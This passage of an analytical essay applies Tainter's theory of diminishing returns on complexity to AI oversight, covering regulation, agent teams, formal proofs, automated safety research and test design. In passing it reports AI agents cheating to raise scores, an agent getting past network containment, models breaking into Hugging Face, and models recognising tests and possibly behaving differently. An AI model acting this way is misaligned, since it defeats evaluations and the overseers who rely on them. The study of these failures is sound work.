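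The measures governments haven't tried yet are better evidence that AI oversight is still on the early part of the curve. Tainter argued that people use cheap solutions first, so returns should still be high where cheap solutions remain. For example, the register of advanced models that Hadfield proposes for the United States would only require developers to disclose what they had built, how they had tested it and what risks they knew of. Most EU countries had not completed a step as simple as naming a contact point. Measures like these could make existing inspectors more useful at little cost.

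Safety teams inside companies may already face diminishing returns, because they have access to the models and far more computing power, and have probably used more of the easy solutions. But OpenAI's repeated redesigns in 2026 suggest that even inside companies, some gaps were easy to close once an incident had exposed them.

Rost tried to compare oversight across different levels of difficulty. He rated six arrangements, from software that helps judges pass sentence to AI companies' voluntary promises, on six qualities such as accountability and the power to make corrections. The arrangements for the most capable systems generally scored worse. He rated accountability as strong for American regulation of medical devices, for example, and as failing for the voluntary promises. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's ratings and that the weakest institutions happen to oversee the strongest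 systems. His comparison therefore can't show whether the lower scores come from harder tasks or weaker overseers.

### Whether more rules could mean less control

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, a preprint from August 2026, claims that new rules can reduce an organization's control over its AI systems, which would be a negative return rather than a diminishing one.

The preprint is mainly about organizations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. It describes four ways regulation could weaken them. Authority becomes split among legal, compliance, ethics and technical departments. Organizations set up committees that look responsible but can't stop anything. They come to depend on outside suppliers whose models they can't inspect. And when something goes wrong, people hesitate because nobody is sure who is allowed to act.

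Each of these is plausible, and the first resembles the control loss that Williamson described in firms. But the preprint offers no new data and states that it doesn't test causes. It cites research that found many AI governance roles to be advisory and short of resources. This is evidence that such roles are often weak, but not that regulation weakened them. A bank with a powerless AI committee may have had just as little control before it set up the committee. It may also depend on an outside supplier because the supplier's model is better than any the bank could build.

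OpenAI's control system is a counterexample, since it added a layer but made it faster to stop a model. The hypothesis can still hold, because it predicts trouble mainly where organizations add procedures without concentrating the authority to act. OpenAI also introduced the system after its own failure, not to comply with a new regulation. A fair test would compare similar banks, only some of which had to follow a new AI rule, and measure how long each took to shut down a faulty system before and after the rule took effect.

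## What AI does to the costs of coordination and checking

AI makes overseers' work harder, but it might also help them do it. In Tainter's theory, a new technique can raise returns for a while, and the Seshat data suggest that writing and money once did this for growing states. AI would do the same if it cut the coordination cost and the checking cost, which is the effort of establishing that a piece of work, a claim or a system is sound. It has cut both sharply for some kinds of work and hardly at all for others.

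### When more agents help

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, which raises the question of whether teams of agents can escape the limits that Brooks and Williamson described. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

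The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with at most four agents. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. In another, they debated until they agreed. The other two had a coordinating agent that divided up the work and checked the results, and in one of these the agents could also talk to each other. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and maximum number of steps, so a team had to divide those steps among its agents.

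| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams in financial analysis succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. Financial work is easy to divide, because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news about its regulators. The Minecraft tasks couldn't be split up this way. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three steps. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, though every agent could already see the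 inventory, and used up its budget on messages. Averaged over all tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents and used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a single agent's success rate on office tasks was well above it and teams that debated still did slightly better. The statistical model behind the threshold explained 37% of the variation in performance on new data, while a simpler version that used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. The full model was better at predicting which arrangement of agents would work best, and was right in 87% of new cases.

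They also estimate that errors multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused during a run, not wrong answers. Failure rates differed much less, with agents working separately failing 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for a single agent.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. A ninth agent might still be worth the extra tokens if it finished an important part of the program, so the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent isn't necessarily the best. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests comparing designs that differ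 by a single agent, which would measure the marginal return directly.

These teams are tiny compared with the ones that companies now use in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. Anthropic has described in more detail a similar effort, in which a team of its agents turned Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The work took 11 days and required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the agents' shared platform.

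The platform kept all these theorems in one tree that showed the dependencies between them. An agent could use a theorem without knowing how another agent had proved it. Anthropic adds that the platform described each theorem in ordinary language, so agents could find and reuse earlier work. The agents therefore had little need to talk to one another. They also had a good plan to follow, because Wiles had already found the proof.

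The big teams' results are consistent with those of Kim and colleagues, who asked how best to divide a fixed budget, whereas OpenAI could spend more. A team of 10,000 agents may gain very little from its last thousand and still solve a problem that no small team could. Nobody has published how much those last thousand contributed. Much of an overseer's work is also harder to divide than a proof. Ten agents can each search a model for a different fault, but someone has to decide whether the faults together make the model too dangerous to release.

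### How people and AI might divide the work

In Garicano's model of hierarchy, workers deal with common problems and pass the hard ones to experts. Ide and Talamàs (2023) add AI to this model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their version, firms can turn computing power into any number of AI agents with the same knowledge, while human time stays scarce.

The result depends on how much the agents know. If they know about as much as routine workers, they take over the routine work and people move to solving exceptional problems. If they know more than most experts, they solve the exceptional problems and more people do routine work. Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only advise people and can't work alone. It benefits the least knowledgeable people most, whereas AI that works alone benefits the most knowledgeable people most and leads to higher total output.

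A testing institute could use the first arrangement. If agents replaced the workers in the earlier example and also settled 80% of cases themselves, each expert could again support 50 of them, so ten experts could support 500. Buying another 500 agents would achieve nothing, because the experts would have no time for their questions. If better agents settled 90% of cases, the same ten experts could support 1,000. The experts' time is the limit, as was the time of the official who had to understand a whole model before approving it.

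The model assumes that anyone who can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. This assumption fits AI poorly, since a system that proves new theorems can miss something a junior inspector would notice. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption and lets people and machines each solve problems that the other can't. Together they can then solve some problems that neither could solve alone, but it also becomes harder to know which cases an agent should escalate.

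The second arrangement makes oversight harder. An expert who knows more than the agents can judge their answers, but an inspector who knows less needs some other way to tell whether those answers are right.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For some questions, people can check an AI's answer without having to trust the AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, with a separate program, the proof checker, confirming each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI writing such a proof sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify thoroughly, and they don't need to read the AI's proof.

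Few organizations used formal verification in the past because it took so long. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specializes in formal verification. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs ran to 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. In the process, Claude found bugs that people had missed for years.

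The two projects proved different things, so the ratio exaggerates the progress. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification says. Claude proved only that certain test programs built from the libraries would finish without crashing or misusing memory. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of computer. A library could meet all of these guarantees and still give wrong answers. Even so, 123 libraries is far more than human experts could have managed in a reasonable time.

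Even with a perfect proof checker, people still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because, although the proof is about 13 million lines long, the theorem fits on one line, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that this line matched the standard version. Software is harder to check because a specification can leave something out. If it says that a program must never send a user's password to another computer but doesn't mention backup files, the program can be proved to meet the specification and still leak passwords through its backups.

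An overseer could use such proofs to check the software around a model. OpenAI's September incident began with a gap in the network settings that were supposed to contain an agent, and a proof might have ruled out some gaps of that kind. But nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a mathematical statement, so a proof checker can't yet verify it.

### Safety research with and without a score

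Much AI safety research lies between these extremes. It can't be reduced to a proof, but researchers can sometimes measure whether a method works. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including lying, flattering users and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

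Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model and received a score from several tests. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a test the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.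 Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents could work for the full 48 hours for $960, not counting the computers they trained models on, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The agents could make 150 attempts because each one took little effort to check. People had already done the most laborious part by building the tests and making sure they measured the right thing. One test per problem wasn't enough, since methods the agents tuned to a single test did not carry over to others.

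Where no test exists, someone has to use judgement, and AI has done badly at that so far. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

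The researchers also found it hard, and their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly about after talking to a colleague, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also left out the close calls. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might help both. But if experts still disagreed after a week of study, a model would have no agreed answer to learn.

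Cheap experiments can partly replace this kind of judgement. At $4 an hour, a laboratory that can't decide between two proposals could try both. But it would still need a good test to tell which one succeeded.

Without one, people have to read what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three such projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of proposed code changes, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when they would.

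### When writing gets cheaper faster than checking

AI may speed up one part of a job more than another. Suppose a safety report used to take 100 hours to write and 10 to check, and AI cuts the writing to 1 hour and the checking to 5.

| | Before AI | With AI | If writing took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to write one report | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Hours to check it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reports from 110 hours of work | 1 | about 18 | 22 |
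| Share of time spent checking | 9% | 83% | 100% |

The same staff now produce 18 times as many reports, but they have gained nearly all they can from faster writing. Making writing instantaneous would add fewer than four reports, whereas halving the checking time again would add 13.

The gain also depends on people being able to switch from writing to checking. In oversight they usually can't, because companies write the reports and a regulator checks them. If the writers keep their 100 hours and the checkers their 10, the companies submit 100 reports and the regulator checks two, leaving 98 unchecked even though checking is twice as fast as before.

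The checkers can't safely skip the work either. In late 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of its own staff's real tasks. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Something like this has happened at arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators look over each submission. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

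Moderators had relied on people being able to write only so many papers. AI removed that limit, so on October 1 arXiv capped each person at two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at a time. Rejected papers count towards the cap. Boboris called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. The cap did not reduce total submissions at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put October's total at about 42,000. The cap affects only people who submit a lot, so it can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting, and members of a team can take turns submitting.

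The biologist Prachee Avasthi objects to the whole approach, arguing that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time moderators have instead of on how much science people are doing (Avasthi, 2026). That is a fair description, since the cap treats a careful researcher with three good results the same as someone with three worthless ones. But arXiv could tell them apart only by checking more papers, and it had too few people to do that. An institution that lacks the capacity to judge quality can still limit numbers. *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* (Jones, 2026) describes other research platforms as facing the same debate.

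A regulator that received a flood of AI-written safety cases could ration them too, but with more dangerous results. Delaying a good paper by a month does little harm. A regulator that limits how many safety cases it reads has to either delay the models or allow some to be released unexamined.

### Whether cheaper compliance brings more rules

*The New Complexity Trap* (2026) argues that if AI makes rules less work to write and follow, governments may respond by making more of them. Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about legal services. Each side in a lawsuit wants to outdo the other. If AI lets both produce ten times as many documents, neither gains an advantage, and the judge has far more to read.

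If AI makes reports cheaper, the government could ask for so many more that the savings disappear. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for a compliance report and AI cuts the price to $5,000. The company still saves money if the government asks for ten reports instead of one. It pays more than before only if the government asks for more than 20. Officials also have to read the reports they ask for, and the lower price doesn't reduce that work.

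More rules wouldn't necessarily be bad. In Becker and Murphy's model, lower coordination costs make larger teams worthwhile, and those teams are better off even though they spend more on coordination per member. Similarly, a safety test that wasn't worth requiring at $100,000 may be well worth requiring at $5,000. But lawmakers may count only the cost to companies, which has fallen, and overlook the cost to the people who have to apply the rule.

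Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier have suggested that a law could take effect only once AI tools can handle compliance cheaply enough. This would suit duties such as keeping records or filing incident reports, where the rule is clear and the work is tedious. It would help less with a duty to make a system "safe", because somebody has to decide what "safe" means. Companies could also automate the paperwork without changing how they behave, and produce thousands of pages like the Nimrod's safety case.

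AI can also help remove rules. In 2025 San Francisco's city attorney used a tool from Stanford University to find hundreds of reports that city law required officials to write, and proposed deleting or merging many of them. A tool like this could also try to compare every rule with every other, which legislators can't do. At one cent a pair, checking all the pairs among a thousand rules would cost about $5,000. But if the AI flagged 1% of the pairs as possible conflicts and a lawyer needed half an hour to review each, the review would take about 2,500 hours. The government would then have to repeal the bad rules, and AI doesn't shorten the hearings or secure the votes needed to do that.

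The tools therefore help most with finding rules that nobody defends, such as requirements to file obsolete reports. When a rule protects a company's profits, lobbyists defend it, and they can use AI too.

### Who checks the checker

One way to address a shortage of checkers is to have AI do the checking. Chen and colleagues already did this, using one AI model to read the code of every proposed method and look for cheating. An AI checker adds little if it shares the blind spots of the AI it is checking, as may well happen when both models come from the same company and learned from similar data.

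*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this worry to AI that does safety research. It argues that companies could end up with "catastrophically misleading" safety cases even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A post with the same title explains that agents that share their training make related errors. Fifty studies that agree may look like overwhelming evidence even when they all rest on one mistaken assumption. People share biases too, but fifty human teams are likely to differ more than fifty copies of one model.

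People can test an AI checker without repeating all its work by planting errors and counting how many it finds. If it catches 90 of 100 planted errors and also finds 45 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which it missed about five. This estimate assumes the real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones. But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and a model that recognizes planted errors as a test may search more carefully for them than for real ones.

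An institution also needs people skilled enough to plant convincing errors and settle the cases that the AI can't. Most experts learned to check reports by writing them, starting with the dull ones. If AI takes over that work, the institution saves money immediately but may find ten years later that nobody on its staff can tell a good report from a bad one. The loss is too slow to appear in yearly comparisons of costs and results. Airlines deal with a similar problem by having pilots practise flying by hand. An oversight institution could have its staff examine some models without AI and compare their findings with the AI's. Those examinations would be slower and more expensive, but they would train the staff and test the checker at the same time.

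## Where the comparison between societies and AI oversight holds and fails

Even if AI makes some kinds of checking cheaper, Tainter's theory predicts that returns will eventually fall again. Whether that prediction applies to the overseers of AI depends on how closely they resemble the societies he studied. The argument below is a reconstruction, which adapts his premises to a subject he doesn't discuss:

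1. Overseers respond to new problems by adding tests, rules and bodies.
2. Each addition has lasting costs.
3. Overseers adopt the cheapest effective measures first.
4. No new method raises the returns again.
5. The money and public consent that support oversight are limited.

Oversight will therefore reach a point where more of it achieves little, and governments or companies may then abandon it.

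### Testing the premises

Construction companies are a closer comparison to AI oversight than Rome is, because they also add rules to prevent accidents. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety clutter* that the rate of serious injuries and deaths in North American construction has stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. They held three focus groups with experienced safety staff and observed work on 11 building sites to find out which safety work was wasteful.

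Overseers tend to respond to problems by adding measures. Raheemy and colleagues note that accidents often lead companies to add safety tasks, while companies have few occasions to remove any. OpenAI likewise expanded its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face. New rules can also create a need for more rules. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter borrows an example from the economist Mancur Olson, in which lobbyists look for loopholes in a rule, regulators try to close them, and the work requires more and more specialists. An AI developer that trains a model just under a compute threshold could start the same cycle if the regulator responds with a second criterion.

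Overseers sometimes simplify instead of adding complexity. For example, the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. But it kept them in the law, so the postponement is weak evidence against the premise that overseers tend to add complexity.

Additions also tend to last. Tainter points out that whatever Roman emperors gave the city's poor soon became the minimum people expected. A safety test may become a minimum in the same way, because an official who drops it will take the blame if an accident follows. Software may differ, since an automated test takes little work to rerun and evaluators can retire it once every model passes, but someone still has to keep it working and read the results. Even measuring whether models recognize tests takes repeated work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that questions that revealed this ability well in one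 model could do little better than chance in another, and therefore chose the questions separately for each model.

It is less clear that overseers adopt the cheapest effective measures first. Tainter says that people do this only as far as their information allows, and overseers of AI often don't know which measures work. The order can go badly wrong, as it has in construction. Raheemy and colleagues cite research finding that most serious accidents on building sites happen where a plan for the work is missing or ignored, or where direct protection against the hazard is missing or inadequate. Companies had apparently added a great deal of paperwork before they had basic protection in place everywhere. When this happens, the latest measure achieves little because it was a poor choice, and a better one may still be cheap. The same may be true of AI oversight, since EU countries have been slow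 to take even simple steps such as naming a contact point. The premise is more plausible inside a company's safety team, where testers who know a model well can look for its obvious faults first.

In the 1980s, Tainter and some economists disagreed about whether new methods could keep raising returns. The economists argued that research could find a substitute for any scarce material, much as builders had replaced expensive wood with masonry and plastic. Tainter replied that organization has no such substitute, and that better information processing reduces the resources it needs only until returns fall again. AI has already made some checking much less work, such as proving that software won't crash, so the premise that no new method can raise returns on oversight is false as a general claim. It may still hold for work that relies on judgement, such as deciding whether a model is safe to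 release. A defender of the argument could claim instead that no method raises returns permanently. The argument would then predict that returns will eventually fall but not when, and overseers might first have many years of rising returns.

Money limits AI oversight less than it limited Rome. The Roman state depended mostly on each year's harvest, while governments now spend so little on overseeing AI that they could multiply the budget without straining their finances. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and public consent may be too. Tainter cites the archaeologist Richard Blanton, who argues that people in Mexico's Valley of Oaxaca stopped supporting the rulers of Monte Albán, its ancient capital, once those rulers had become ineffective at settling disputes and nobody needed their protection from the rival city of Teotihuacan. AI overseers could lose support in a similar way if years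 without a disaster convinced voters that the danger had passed, even if the overseers had prevented the disasters.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all five premises are true. Returns can fall and still be high. If AI systems also become more dangerous every year, as the machine did in the example of the two inspectorates, the next measure may be worth as much as the previous one. The argument also needs the premise that the return will fall below the cost.

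Critics also disagree about whether AI oversight is too complex or too simple. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* attributes a loss of control to added procedures. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that rules too simple for the systems they govern create an illusion of control, and recommends institutions that learn as they go. Both could be right about the same institution, because a regulator that never revises its rules can end up with too many and still have none that fits a new kind of model.

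### A small part of society, and a fast-moving one

The failure of an oversight body would not be a collapse in Tainter's sense. If Britain closed its AI Security Institute, the country would have one fewer specialist body and be almost as complex as before. The government could later reopen the institute or give its work to another department.

Tainter thought that smaller problem-solving efforts could also end in termination, collapse or dependence on large subsidies. But a society has to get its subsidy from outside or from a new source of energy, while a public institute can get one from the treasury. A new government might close an institute whose returns were still high, or keep paying for one that had stopped achieving anything. The end of an institute is therefore much weaker evidence of falling returns than the end of a state.

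Tainter's societies also changed more slowly than AI does. Roman emperors took about two centuries to make their silver coins nearly worthless. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and the first of its postponed high-risk duties are due to start in December 2027. At the pace METR estimated in 2025, the length of task a leading AI model can complete would grow about fifty-fold between those dates.

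AI is developing so quickly that overseers face more risk from measures going out of date than from measures piling up. An institute founded in 2023 has had little time to accumulate useless measures, but its first tests may already be too easy for the newest models.

However, Tainter's point about keeping reserves for a sudden shock becomes more important. A testing institute that commits all its staff to scheduled evaluations will have nobody free when a developer releases a model with an unexpected ability.

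### Systems that can recognize a test

Tainter's theory allows for people who respond to what a state does, such as peasants who flee from taxes and enemies who copy a new weapon. An AI system may respond to oversight in ways that affect the measurements overseers rely on, whereas soil doesn't behave differently when a farmer measures the harvest.

Li and colleagues asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing and 1 means that a model always rates a test as more test-like than a real interaction. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's earlier ones. These scores show that models can recognize many tests when asked, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

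The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between settings. It also cites research finding that a model's behaviour changes little when it says it is in a test. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model for misalignment because the model said it was in a test so often that the evaluator thought the results would be unreliable.

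In most of Tainter's examples returns fall gradually, as miners dig deeper or farmers work longer hours. Returns on testing could fall more suddenly. If a new model recognizes every test and behaves well whenever it does, an evaluator who learned a great deal from testing the previous model may learn almost nothing from testing this one. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it recognizes that its actions have no real consequences.

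### When the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen

The benefits of AI oversight are harder to measure than the taxes from a new Roman province if overseers are mainly trying to prevent a catastrophe that is unlikely in any given year. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that failures can cascade, and they point to the connections between AI systems and critical infrastructure. A measure that makes such a disaster slightly less likely has almost no visible effect, but it may still be worth adopting.

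In this invented example, an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. Without tests, it has a 1% chance of happening each year. Each test costs $20 million a year.

| Test added | Yearly chance of catastrophe with this test | Expected damage the test prevents each year | Damage prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600% | $4 billion | $200 |
| Second | 0.520% | $800 million | $40 |
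| Third | 0.500% | $200 million | $10 |
| Fourth | 0.490% | $100 million | $5 |
| Fifth | 0.489% | $10 million | $0.50 |

The fourth test prevents only a fortieth as much damage as the first, but it is still worth five times its cost. Nobody could confirm this by counting catastrophes, because over ten years the test lowers the chance of one from about 4.9% to 4.8%.

The same reasoning makes it easy to defend a useless test. The fifth test isn't worth its cost, yet the amounts of risk that the fourth and fifth tests remove differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. No regulator can estimate risks that precisely, and anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can make almost any measure look worthwhile. Overseers therefore need other evidence that a test works, such as whether it finds deliberately planted faults.

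In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) made a more detailed calculation that includes diminishing returns. His main scenario assumes a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction after ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. Spending one year's GDP, a country's total yearly output, would remove 0.25 percentage points. Spending the same amount again would remove only half as much. Jones values each American life at about $10 million and ignores future generations. He still finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would remove about two-thirds of the removable risk.

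This result depends heavily on how well the spending reduces risk, which Jones had to assume. He ran the model 10 million times with different values, and the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in 33% of the runs the best amount was zero, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that avoiding an AI catastrophe would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, even if the risk were only about 1%. They compare a risky future with a completely safe one, so this figure is the value of removing all the risk. A particular regulator or test would remove only part of it and be worth correspondingly less.

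According to *AI Safety* (2024), a safety measure could even do harm by delaying a failure until AI systems are more powerful, when the failure may do more damage. Suppose a measure halves the chance of a failure but delays it until a system can do ten times as much harm. The expected damage is then five times what it would be without the measure. To break even, the measure would have to reduce the chance of failure by 90%. That might be possible if people used the delay to develop better safeguards. *AI Safety* is pessimistic about this, predicting that the bottlenecks that limit existing safeguards will limit later ones too.

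### What happens when people give up

Tainter thinks that many people can gain when a complex society collapses. In his account, the Chaco people of the American Southwest did not reorganize to survive a final drought because doing so would have taken too much effort for what it achieved. People who grew their own food lost some services, but they no longer had to support a hierarchy. He acknowledges that collapse doesn't always turn out well in the long run. The Maya region lost much of its population, though he considers the link between this loss and the collapse unclear.

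If governments abandoned AI oversight, they would save money on inspectors and companies would save money on compliance, but the models would still be in use and any danger from them would remain. A Roman farmer who left the empire's control stopped paying its taxes but also lost its protection. An AI company that avoids a safety test, by contrast, keeps the savings while the public bears most of the risk. The company may therefore oppose a test that is well worth its cost to society, so its opposition is poor evidence that the returns on oversight are low.

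An oversight body can also fail without closing. Tainter warned in 2006 that an institution may survive a crisis by giving up some of its goals. A regulator could do this by approving every model after a quick look at the paperwork. It would be cheap to run and might last for decades, but the public would be hardly any safer than if the regulator had closed.

Dropping measures that achieve nothing would bring relief. Raheemy and colleagues distinguish safety work that is inherently worthless from useful work that has become wasteful because it is excessive, irrelevant to the job or hard for workers to use. A company can abolish the worthless work, but it should try to redesign the rest. The researchers warn that companies that cut too broadly may accidentally weaken their protection. They also acknowledge that there is not yet enough evidence to say that wasteful safety work causes serious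 accidents.

### Whether rivals can cut back alone

The competing states Tainter described kept up their armies because a state that cut back alone risked conquest. In 1988 he wrote that it would be as foolish for a country to slow its economy alone as to disarm alone. AI companies face similar pressure to keep improving their models, since customers can move to a better one. But competition may tempt these companies to spend less on oversight such as testing, whereas it led Maya cities to spend more on defence.

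Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year without thorough testing. Testing costs $1 billion, and if only one company tests, it also loses $3 billion in sales to its faster rival.

| | If the rival tests | If the rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Company's earnings if it tests | $9 billion | $6 billion |
| Company's earnings if it doesn't test | $13 billion | $10 billion |

Each company earns more by not testing, whatever its rival does. A law requiring both to test would cost each $1 billion but wouldn't put either at a disadvantage.

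The companies would also do better if they agreed not to test at all. In an arms race, an agreement to cut back can benefit everyone, because if all sides cut their armies equally, each saves money and stays about as secure as before. An agreement among AI companies to cut testing would save them money but make everyone else less safe.

However, companies have more freedom than Tainter's rival states. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, it risked losing customers, but no rival took over the company. A government can also impose one rule on all the companies in its country, whereas competing Maya cities had no such authority above them.

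States are therefore closer to Tainter's case. A government that expects AI to determine its military strength may hesitate to slow its own companies while a rival's companies continue. But a state can simplify its oversight without falling behind by replacing a check that takes many resources with one that takes fewer and works as well. Byzantium did something similar with its army while under attack.

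Tainter also suggests that people who can't escape a system try to change it. European peasants would have gained little if one state had fallen and a similar one had replaced it, so they sought more say in political decisions. Similarly, companies that need European customers can't easily avoid the AI Act, so they have a strong reason to lobby for different rules.

### How much of Tainter's reasoning applies

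| Premise or assumption | Does it apply to AI oversight? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers respond to problems by adding measures | Carries over | Accidents prompt additions, and few occasions arise for removing any |
| Additions have lasting costs | Carries over | Even automated tests need upkeep and people to read the results |
| The cheapest effective measures come first | Carries over in part | Overseers often don't know what works, and some cheap steps remain |
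| No new method raises the returns | Carries over in part | AI has made proofs much cheaper but has helped less with judgement |
| Money and consent are limited | Carries over in part | Budgets could grow a lot, but skilled staff are scarce and public support may fade |
| Failure means the collapse of a society | Fails | An oversight body is a small part of a society, which can replace it |
| Costs build up over generations | Fails | AI models change within months, so measures may be outdated before they accumulate |
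| Spare capacity helps to survive shocks | Carries over | New models can have abilities that nobody planned for |
| Returns fall gradually | Carries over in part | A model that recognizes tests could make them useless all at once |
| Visible results show what a measure is worth | Fails | The main benefit may be a rare catastrophe that doesn't happen |
| Giving up can bring relief | Carries over in part | Companies and governments save money, but the danger remains |
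| Rivals can't afford to simplify alone | Carries over in part | Rivalry pushes companies to improve their models but can also push them to test less |

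## Oversight designs meant to contain complexity

Several people who want stronger AI oversight also want to avoid adding more and more rules to the same institutions. Their designs usually lower one cost, but that cost can shift to someone else. The designers seldom track these shifts, so most of the accounting below is a reconstruction.

### Private regulators that compete for clients

Gillian Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World* argued that law had become too complex, slow and expensive for a global digital economy, and that governments should let private companies compete to supply some of it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) applied the idea to AI, where rules go out of date even faster. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Gillian Hadfield on Regulatory Markets, Silly Rules, and why Humans Invented Law*, she recommended three books, including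 Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies*. She evidently finds Tainter useful, but this doesn't show that her proposal came from his theory.

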